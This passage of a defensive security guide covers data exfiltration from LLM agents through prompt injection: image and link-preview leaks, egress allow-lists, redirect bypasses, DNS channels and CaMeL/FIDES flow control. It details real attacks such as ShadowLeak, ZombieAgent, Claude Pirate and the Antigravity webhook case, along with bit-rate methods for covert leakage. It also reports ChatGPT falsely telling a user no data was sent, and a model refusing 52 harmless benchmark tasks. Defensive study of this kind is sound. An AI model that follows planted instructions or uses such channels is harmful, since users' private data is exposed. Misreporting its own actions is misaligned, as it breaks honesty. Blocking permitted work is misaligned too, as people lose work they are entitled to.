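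2. The chat turns it into a request to the shop's proxy, with the full address inside.
3. The browser finds that the proxy is on the chat's own host and sends the request.
4. The proxy contacts the attacker's server at the full address and delivers the details.

This would make the shop's own site, which is the safest entry in the policy (`'self'`), fetch addresses on request, as the Bing relay does.

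The alternatives leak less.

| Method | What can still leak through images | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| No outside images | Nothing | All pictures from other sites |
| Copy each picture when its source arrives | Nothing from the conversation | Pictures that the model finds later |
| Proxy that accepts only signed addresses | Information in the choice and order of pictures | Pictures that the application has not signed |
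| Load a picture only after a click | Whatever the address contains, if the user approves | A click and a few seconds for each picture |

The safety of copying pictures depends on when the shop does it. If the shop saves the pictures in an email when the email arrives, the model has not yet read the email, so the picture addresses contain only what the sender wrote. The sender may learn that the email arrived, as with any tracking image. If the shop instead copies a picture when the model mentions it, the copying program is another open proxy.

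A signed proxy can be stricter than GitHub's was. The application can sign only the addresses of pictures that belong to the current conversation, and can fetch and store each picture when it signs the address. The proxy then serves its stored copies, so displaying the pictures doesn't create a pattern of requests that outsiders can see.

Click-to-load suits a general chat application, whose owner can't predict which pictures users will want. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* reports that HuggingChat, a chat application for various models, rendered images from any site, so an instruction planted on a web page could leak figures from a user's confidential document. PromptArmor reported the problem on 1 December 2025 and published after receiving no response. It recommends showing the user the full address and asking before loading an outside image, and adding a strong CSP.

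Those two recommendations are awkward to combine, because a policy that blocks outside images also blocks the ones the user approves, and allowing them removes the policy's protection against a mistake in the approval code. The application's server can solve this by fetching each approved image and sending it from its own host. Users may still approve an image whose address leaks data, because encoded data looks like the random characters in many harmless addresses.

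Another option for Google's and OpenAI's assistants is to load an address automatically only if it is already public. Embrace The Red describes this as worth adopting but incomplete, because an attacker can still leak small amounts of data.

For the support assistant, the first row of the table is sufficient, because the only pictures staff need are attachments.

### Link previews in messaging programs

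The chat page's CSP has no effect on link previews in messaging apps, because the messaging company's servers usually fetch the linked pages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that when an agent replies through such an app, a preview can turn an attack that needs a click into a zero-click one.

OpenClaw, an agent that people often run through messaging programs, was exposed by default when they used it with Telegram. The settings that turn previews off are short:

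| Where the agent posts | Setting |
|---|---|
| Telegram, through OpenClaw | `linkPreview: false` in the Telegram part of OpenClaw's configuration file |
| Slack | `"unfurl_links": false` and `"unfurl_media": false` with each message |

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, shares the researcher Johann Rehberger's Slack settings for turning off link previews and notes that Discord fetches links as well. An application has to send the Slack settings with every message, so a developer should put them in the one function that posts to Slack. Readers lose the picture and title under each link, which matters little in a support channel. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to let customers turn previews off for a single channel while keeping them elsewhere. It also runs a test page that shows whether an agent's messages trigger previews.

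These settings cover only messages that the application posts itself. In the shop, staff paste the assistant's answers into a messaging program, so the shop needs to turn previews off in that program if it can. If it can't, the chat's copy button should replace the names of unlisted sites with a note that a link was removed. The chat already reduces an unlisted link to its host name, but the part before the first dot can contain a customer's details, and a messaging program may turn the name back into a link.

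## Limiting which addresses an agent or its sandbox may contact

An agent's web requests often come from its developer's servers, where neither a browser policy nor the customer's firewall can block them. Radware (2025) demonstrated this with ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that compiles reports from the web and the user's mail and files. The attacker emailed instructions to the user. When the agent later read the mailbox, it followed them and sent private data to the attacker from OpenAI's servers. The user never had to open the email, and the traffic left no trace on the user's computer or company network.

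Egress is the traffic that leaves an application, agent or sandbox. To control it, a developer needs a rule about which addresses the software may contact, and must enforce that rule somewhere the model cannot bypass it.

### Domains, exact addresses and typed addresses

| Rule | What the agent may open | What can still go wrong | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted domains | Any address on a listed site | A listed site stores data for the attacker or passes it on | Every site that nobody has listed |
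| Permitted exact addresses | Complete addresses on a list, such as an index of public pages | The agent's choice of address reveals something | New pages and private links |
| Addresses the user typed | Addresses in the user's own messages | The user pastes in an attacker's text | Pages that the agent finds by itself |

A rule that allows a domain still lets the model write the rest of the address. Willison describes how the email assistant Superhuman leaked dozens of messages this way in January 2026. One of its permitted sites was docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, and a form can save data in the address that opens it. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

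An exact-address rule stops the model from leaking a customer's name by adding it to a permitted address, because the longer address isn't on the list. The rule protects data only if the model controls nothing else in the request. Headers and a request body can also carry data, so the tool should send only plain GET requests, which fetch a page, with headers the developer has fixed.

The third rule depends on the application separating what the user typed from other text. Anthropic offers developers a web-fetching tool that accepts addresses from "user messages", but Willison notes that many applications paste untrusted text into those messages. The support assistant's summary feature does this when it joins a staff member's request to the morning's mail. The tool would then treat an address written by a stranger as one the user had supplied. To prevent this, the shop's code would have to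 collect addresses from the chat box before adding anything else. Anthropic's tool also accepts addresses from search results and some other tools. A developer can restrict it to listed domains, which Willison considers a much stronger protection, provided none of those domains can leak data.

Users can also be tricked into supplying a malicious address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee by email to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction for Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A list of permitted domains would have blocked the request, but a rule allowing any address the user typed would not have, because the address was in the employee's own prompt.

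### Checking again after every redirect

A developer can enforce a rule in the tool that fetches pages or in a proxy, a program that all traffic must pass through. A proxy also covers programs that the model writes and runs. The fetching tool receives the complete address, but a proxy can normally read only the host name of encrypted traffic, so it can enforce a domain rule but not an exact-address rule unless it decrypts the traffic. Neither has access to what the user typed unless the application passes it on.

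Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so a check made only at the start misses the final destination. The tool should turn this off and check each address itself:

```python
def fetch(address):
    for _ in range(5):
        check(address)    # causes an error if the rule forbids it
        reply = requests.get(address, allow_redirects=False, timeout=10)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
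            return reply
        address = urljoin(address, reply.headers["Location"])
    raise requests.TooManyRedirects
```

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how redirects could defeat ChatGPT's check for safe addresses. The check always accepted bing.com addresses, and Bing's search results used bing.com links that redirected to the listed sites. An attacker whose site appeared in Bing therefore had a link to it that would pass the check. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published.

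Redirects are less likely to leak data under an exact-address rule, because the receiving site picks the next address and the model adds nothing to it. But a public page could still redirect the tool to a machine inside the company, such as TicketOracle's administrative interface. The check should also look up the host name and reject the request if the result is a private network address. The tool has to connect to the network address it checked, because a second lookup may return a different one. A proxy can do this more easily than most fetching tools, since it makes the connection itself.

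None of these checks detects a relay like Bing's image search, because it never redirects the agent.

### From url_safe to ZombieAgent

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules over two years, as researchers kept finding ways around them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the first version. It appeared in December 2023, more than eight months after the site's author reported that images could leak data. Before the chat page loaded an image, it sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe and loaded the image only if the service approved the address.

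OpenAI did not explain how url_safe made its decisions. The researcher tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, so he could still spell out short pieces of text with images. Each client program had to call url_safe itself. The iPhone app did not, so it was still open to the original attack. He recommended moving the check to the server and limiting the number of images in an answer.

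In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent opened the attacker's address with its own browsing tool, so the attack did not depend on what the chat displayed. Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. According to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI fixed it by early August and confirmed the fix on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as supplied, without adding anything to them.

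The same firm then got around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplied a complete address for each letter and digit, and one for spaces. ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening these addresses one at a time. It never modified an address, so it stayed within the rule. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and three days later sent OpenAI a version that worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

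The rule had failed because it covered changes to an address but not where the address came from, so an attacker could supply as many addresses as the attack needed. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Ars Technica, January 2026) reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user typed it.

Anthropic's fetching tool for Claude had a similar gap, which Ayush Paul exploited through chains of links. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, adds that Paul's site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so someone who checked it in an ordinary browser would have seen nothing suspicious.

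### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, describes the design that resulted:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web much as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or image automatically, ChatGPT looks for the exact address in the crawler's records.
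3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user. The warning shows the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation. The user can still open it.

This only works if the crawler collects addresses independently of users' conversations. Otherwise, an address containing someone's private data could get into the index, and ChatGPT would then load it without the user's approval. An address the crawler found on the open web is much less likely to contain a user's secrets.

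OpenAI gives two reasons for not using a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which can take an agent from a trusted site to an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list could cover, so a strict list would cause frequent false alarms and teach users to click through them.

The redirect argument is weaker, because a tool can check each redirect. The false-alarm argument is strong for a general assistant like ChatGPT, but it hardly applies to the shop, whose assistant needs only a few sites. An index also produces false alarms, for instance when a user wants to read a page published an hour ago or a document a colleague shared through a private link.

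OpenAI claims only that the design prevents an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself. It does not claim that the pages are truthful or free of planted instructions. A user who clicks through the warning can still send the data, so the claim covers only quiet leaks.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the design a significant improvement but warns that OpenAI may not apply it everywhere, because a developer building a new feature may not know that the check exists. The iPhone and Mac apps lacked the earlier check for a similar reason. A company can reduce the risk by giving its developers a single fetching function that includes the check and blocking all other outgoing traffic at the network level.

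### How much a choice of address can reveal

An attacker can publish ordinary pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and then use them the way ZombieAgent used its ready-made addresses. Embrace The Red notes that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. It also notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this weakness.

A request to one of *N* addresses carries log₂ *N* bits, as with CamoLeak's images, so an attacker with 36 addresses receives 5.17 bits per request. A 16-digit number, the length of many payment card numbers, has 10¹⁶ possible values, or 16 × log₂ 10 = 53.15 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least 11 requests to obtain it (53.15 / 5.17 = 10.3), and fewer if the index has more pages.

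| Indexed addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 16 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 4 |

With 10,000 pages, each request can reveal four digits. These request counts are minimums. To send the number in 11 requests, the agent would first have to convert it to base 36. Sending one digit per request is simpler but takes 16 requests.

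Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, suggests two ways to make this harder. ChatGPT could store each page for a few minutes and reuse the stored copy, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Either way, the attacker would see each address at most once while the restriction lasted.

How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can see the order of the requests. If the order is lost, the attacker learns only which of the 36 addresses the agent opened. There are 2³⁶ possible combinations, so the attacker can learn at most 36 bits from the whole session, too few for the 16-digit number. Rehberger observed in 2023 that image requests from a browser may arrive out of order. But an agent that opens one page after another preserves the order, so 36 addresses used at most once each can carry almost 140 bits, and 11 requests are still enough for the number.

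The attacker can also make the order irrelevant by adding addresses. ZombieAgent did this with a separate address for each character in each position. A 16-digit number then needs 160 addresses, of which the agent opens 16, once each and in any order. If each address instead stood for one binary digit, opened for 1 and left unopened for 0, 54 would be enough, because 2⁵⁴ is greater than 10¹⁶. Rehberger's proposals therefore force the attacker to get more pages indexed, but they don't cap how much can leak. He presents them as additional obstacles, and had not checked whether ChatGPT already used them.

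A per-session limit also resets with each new session. Radware got ChatGPT to store planted instructions in its memory, so it leaked data in later conversations too. At 36 bits per conversation, an attacker could extract the 16-digit number over several conversations.

Limiting the number of requests helps more, though it also restricts research. Developers can cap the number of fetches in Anthropic's fetching tool, and Willison's example sets the cap at five. Five choices among 36 addresses carry 25.8 bits, but five among 10,000 carry 66.4, more than the 16-digit number contains. A developer who must close the leak completely can have the agent read only stored copies of pages, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode.

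For most users, leaking a few bits per request is much better than allowing an address that can contain a whole email, but it is still enough to steal a login code. A six-digit code contains 19.9 bits, and each choice among 36 addresses conveys about 5.2 bits, so four requests can reveal the code.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how well several defences stopped an agent from sending data out. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. A user asked it to summarise a web page, and the program placed the page's text and metadata in the model's input, next to a secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server.

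The researchers tested 16 combinations of three variables: where the instruction was on the page, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, and data leaked in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

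They then tested each defence 30 times on one combination, in which the instruction was in the page's main text and the agent reached the page directly and sent the secret in one piece.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following instructions from web pages | 20 | 66.7% |
| Delimiters that mark web content as untrusted | 30 | 100% |
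| Both of these | 17 | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 0 | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0 | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0% |

With the allow-list, the model tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, and the code blocked every request. But Lan and colleagues had deliberately given the attacker a domain clearly outside the list, so working code was certain to block it. The test didn't cover attacks through a site on the list. They acknowledge that attackers could use hacked sites or open redirects on trusted ones.

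The zeros for the filters are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any path that contains certain words, including "collect", which appears in the researchers' example of an attack address. An attacker could use an address without those words. With the filter for random-looking values switched on, the model did not try to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values because of the monitoring, but a filter that runs after the model has written a request should not affect what the model writes.

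Splitting the secret into four pieces makes each request look less suspicious, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The success rate fell from about 99% to 77%. The paper's figures on how well splitting hides the data need caution. Sensitive data reportedly appeared in the first request in 26.3% of these runs but somewhere in the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible by the paper's own definition.

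The 88.1% figure also doesn't indicate how current products would perform. The model is small, its system prompt was minimal, and the researchers made the secret easy to find in order to establish a baseline. A better model would probably attempt fewer requests, and the allow-list would still block those it did attempt.

### Name lookups in ChatGPT's sandbox

ChatGPT runs Python code in a container that blocks direct connections to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that data could still be sent out of the container through DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a numeric network address.

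A DNS lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one responsible for the domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and read the names looked up under the domain. Code in the container could send data by writing it into the first part of such a name. Since a full name can have up to 253 characters, one lookup can carry far more data than a choice among 36 addresses. The replies could also carry commands back, which gave the researchers remote control of the container.

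In one demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results, the patient's name and the model's medical assessment went to the researchers' server. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT said it hadn't. According to Check Point Research, the model acted as if the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and completed the fix on 20 February 2026.

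A sandbox that may contact a few sites can avoid this by leaving name lookups to its proxy. The program in the sandbox gives the proxy a name, and the proxy looks it up only if it is on the allow-list. A sandbox with no permitted sites needs no lookups. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so a developer will have to configure or replace them.

### When the attacker has an account on a permitted service

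Claude can also run code in a sandbox. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* examined the sandbox's default network setting, "Package managers only", which is meant to let Claude install software and do little else. The first address on the setting's allow-list was api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's own services, including file storage.

In the attack, a document contained instructions and the attacker's API key, the password that identifies an account to the service. Claude saved private data from the user's past chats in a file and uploaded it with that key, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. A single upload could contain 30 megabytes. The researcher reported the attack on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, it said closing the report had been a mistake.

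The flaw was still there in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that used it against Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic had released a preview of Cowork two days earlier.

In its later account, Anthropic says it had thought of the allow-list as a filter on destinations, but now considers each entry a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function that the site offers. Anthropic could not remove the entry because Cowork needs the service to run, so it added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to the service only if the request carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. The check has to be in the virtual machine because Anthropic's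 servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Other common entries have the same weakness. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, so an agent that may install packages from there could also publish a user's data. A company can instead have its agents install packages from an internal copy of the registry that doesn't accept their uploads, but developers then have to wait for someone to add any package the copy lacks.

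The program that enforces the list can also fail. SecurityWeek reports two flaws in the network sandbox of Claude Code. In one, which Anthropic fixed on 26 November 2025, the sandbox allowed all traffic under a setting that should have blocked it all. In the other, a specially written host name got a forbidden site past the filter. Anthropic says the established sandboxing software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed in Cowork was the proxy it wrote itself. A team should therefore use a well-tested proxy if it can, and should test the "block everything" setting before relying on it.

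### A logging site on Antigravity's default list

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack on Google Antigravity, whose agents can control a browser that has a list of permitted sites. The default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it, so the attack needed neither a relay nor an unusual account. Programmers use the site for testing, which may be why it was on the list.

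In the demonstration, a user asked for help with an integration guide found online. Text hidden in the guide made the agent collect code and passwords from the project and open a webhook.site URL containing them. Antigravity's settings prevented the agent from reading the password file with its file tool, but the operating system still allowed access, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command.

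Google warned new users about data leaks, and PromptArmor did not report the flaw privately because Google already knew of the risk. Willison notes that Google listed such leaks as a known issue it was working to fix. He advises developers to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage.

A team that adopts such a product should read the default list and remove anything it does not need. PromptArmor shows where to look in several products.

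| Product | Where to find the list |
|---|---|
| Claude chat | Organisation settings, under code execution and network egress |
| Claude Code on a user's computer | `sandbox.network.allowedDomains` in the managed settings |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Network access settings of each cloud environment |
| Codex on a user's computer | Network section of `managed_config.toml` |
| Codex in the cloud | Agent internet access settings of each environment |

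### Rules for the shop's servers

The support assistant can use a domain rule because its "track parcel" tool contacts only the shop's couriers. An index of public pages would not work, since each parcel's tracking page has its own private address. The tool checks that the order number belongs to the open case, then builds the address from the courier's tracking number stored in the database.

| Part of the system | What it may contact | Where the shop enforces this | What the shop gives up |
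|---|---|---|---|
| "Track parcel" | The couriers' tracking hosts | In the tool and again in a proxy | Tracking with a new courier until a developer adds it |
| The rest of the chat server | The database, the mail server and the model provider | In the firewall and the proxy | Outside services for error reports and usage statistics |
| Virtual machine for charts | Nothing, including DNS servers | In the virtual machine's network settings | Live data from other sites |

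An email that deceives the model can at most make it look up the open case's parcels. The courier receives tracking numbers it issued, and the attacker receives nothing. If a courier moves its tracking pages to another host, lookups fail until a developer updates the lists in the tool and the proxy.

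## Measuring what the fixes cost in normal use

Every rule so far takes something away from users of the support assistant, such as a clickable link, a search across customers or a new courier's tracking page. If the rules block their work too often, staff may paste customers' emails into another chatbot that has no rules. The shop therefore needs to know how much legitimate work a rule will block, and it can find out before enforcing the rule.

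### Trying a rule before enforcing it

The easiest test is a replay, in which the developer runs the new rule over a few weeks of logged tool calls, links and image addresses and lists everything it would have blocked. Someone who knows the work then sorts the list into legitimate actions, mistakes and attacks.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether a risky action may go ahead, instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test that replayed 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and a slower check of the flagged calls cut this to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the slower check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

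At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if wrong blocks were independent.

A replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after a block. Claude usually finds another way to finish, while other agents may give up. To count unfinished tasks, the developer has to rerun a sample of tasks with the rule on, in a copy of the system. A short log can also miss rare tasks. If a rule blocks none of 300 legitimate actions, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could still be about 1%.

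In report-only mode, a rule runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Browsers support this for a CSP, which the server sends under a different header name:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: img-src 'self'; report-to csp
```

The server can send a report-only policy alongside the enforced one, so the shop can try out a stricter image list while the old one stays in force. For rules in the shop's own code, the developer can add a setting that logs each action the rule would refuse but lets it through. The new rule blocks nothing during the trial, so a team that knows of a working attack should enforce the rule first and measure afterwards.

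Staff don't request exceptions to a rule that isn't blocking anything, so the shop has to enforce the rule for a few of them for a week or two to count requests.

### Three strictness levels for the support assistant

Suppose the shop tries three levels of restriction on links and replies. The figures below are invented and cover one week with 1,000 legitimate tasks. The shop assumes each unfinished task takes a person five extra minutes.

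| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickable links | Any https site | The shop and its couriers | None |
| Replies, after staff approval | Any address | The address on file | No reply tool; staff copy the text into their mail program |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 3 | 60 | 400 |
| Tasks left unfinished | 2 | 18 | 240 |
| Exception requests in a small trial | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Extra staff time | 10 minutes | 1.5 hours | 20 hours |
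| What a planted email can still do | Send a customer's details to a stranger after one careless click | Put false statements into a reply to the customer | Put false statements into a draft |

The shop chooses the middle level, which takes 80 minutes a week more than the loose level but prevents replies from going to strangers. The strict level would take another 18.5 hours a week and add little protection, because the middle level already limits replies to the customer's own address.

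It then sorts the 18 unfinished tasks by cause and finds that 11 were replies to customers who had written from a second email address. Staff can add the second address to the customer's record once the customer has confirmed it from the first. This leaves seven unfinished tasks a week without changing the rule on replies.

### Tracking where each value came from

Banning a tool also blocks its harmless uses. For example, if the shop forbids the assistant from sending anything after it has read a stranger's email, staff can't ask it to summarise an emailed complaint and send the summary to the returns team.

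Data-flow tracking can allow it. The application labels each value with its source and who may read it, and passes the labels on to anything made from that value. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several recent defences that use such labels to decide whether data may influence a sensitive action. In the example, the member of staff supplied the recipient, so the recipient is trusted. The summary came from the email and is untrusted, but the returns team may read it, so the message goes out. If the email had supplied the recipient, the application would have blocked the message.

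The hard part is the language model. Once it has read a stranger's email, its decision to send a message has to count as untrusted too. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables, which the planning model never reads.
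3. If a task involves reading the text, for example to summarise it, a second model without tools does that.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy for that tool.

Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. Its planning model works one step at a time and receives variable names in place of untrusted text. The model may open a variable, but its whole context then counts as untrusted and the policy blocks sensitive tools. Anything made partly from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. If a summary draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read it.

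### How many tasks agents finish under CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, split the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among several cooperating agents. They tested five models with and without CaMeL on every agent, measuring how many of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks each model solved and running 949 attack cases per model in each set-up.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
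|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. It solved 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

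With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 13 percentage points and prevented no attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to show a benefit, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found weaknesses in every frontier model tested.

Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL fixes its plan before it sees any data. If an email shows that the calendar is also needed, an ordinary agent can make the extra call, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. *APEX* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for other defences that fix the plan, which must either refuse a legitimate change or judge it using text that the attacker may have influenced. On a second benchmark, some CaMeL agents also continued with the wrong data. One agent returned readings for a different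 period from the one requested, and the program that called it did not check.

Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so these losses come from the fixed plan. Agents would probably finish even fewer tasks with the policies on. The few successful attacks succeeded when one agent pasted outside text into its instructions to another agent, which treated the text as trusted. A version that passes such text separately stopped all of these attacks, but GPT-5.5 then solved only 66.0% of the tasks.

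Other tests of CaMeL gave much worse results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL solved 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks through an adapter, while the paper's own system solved 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often after printing a list of emails or bills. Both papers propose rival systems and adapted CaMeL to their own set-ups, so their figures may understate what it can do. A team that adopts CaMeL without much tuning could still see similar results.

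A low attack rate can therefore hide a large loss of function. *CT0* (2026) gives a small example with two guards. One cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With the other, only 2 attacks succeeded and 22 harmless tasks were completed.

### FIDES against a blanket rule

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with GPT-4o. A blanket rule stopped an agent from using sensitive tools once it had read any untrusted text. They tested whether hiding untrusted text would restore the function lost under that rule.

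| Kind of task | No rules | Blanket rule | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |

No real attack succeeded under either set of rules, while 152 succeeded without rules. FIDES recovered 15 to 28 percentage points in three of the four areas. Travel was the exception, partly because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the blanket rule did not reduce performance there. GPT-4o also handled the variables badly. Using the reasoning model o1 raised the FIDES travel result to 68%.

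In most of the failures Costa and colleagues inspected, FIDES worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a rule based on where data came from can't distinguish that from an attack.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because in practice a person would often need to approve each of its consequential actions. They counted these approvals and built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce them. Prudentia's model is given the policies, so it can plan around them, and it can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The table gives their AgentDojo results for GPT-5.

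| Agent | Tasks finished | Finished without human help | Approvals across all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure, tracking saves people work. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that whoever answers the prompts will always stop an attack. Endorsement also makes a mistake more harmful, because one careless "yes" to a malicious email lets all ten of its jobs run.

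### What tracking costs to build and run

The extra model calls add expense and delay. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that an average task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents under the blanket rule, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, which they had not tried to make cheaper. At 1,000 tasks a week, the highest figure comes to about $63 a week.

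Developers' time is likely to cost more, because someone has to label the data each tool returns and write a policy for each tool. CaMeL also needs an exact description of every tool's output, because its program has to process results that the planning model never sees. Open-ended work needs much longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

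The tracking can also have gaps, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover what the tracking misses. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no refund" and changes it to "refund" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, CaMeL may still label the variable as trusted, although its value depends on the email.

The shop can get much of the benefit without full tracking. Each case session is limited to one customer, so the application does not need to label each value to determine where the private data came from and who may read it. Full tracking makes more sense for an assistant that has to combine many people's data in one task.

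### How often people approve without reading

When a rule would block too much, the usual compromise is to ask a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

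The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, and Anthropic was promoting the alternative. The decline during a session is harder to explain that way, although the people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. This undermines the assumption behind Prudentia's approvals and weakens Meta's Rule of Two wherever the rule relies on human approval. Auto mode is a model that also makes mistakes, so Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

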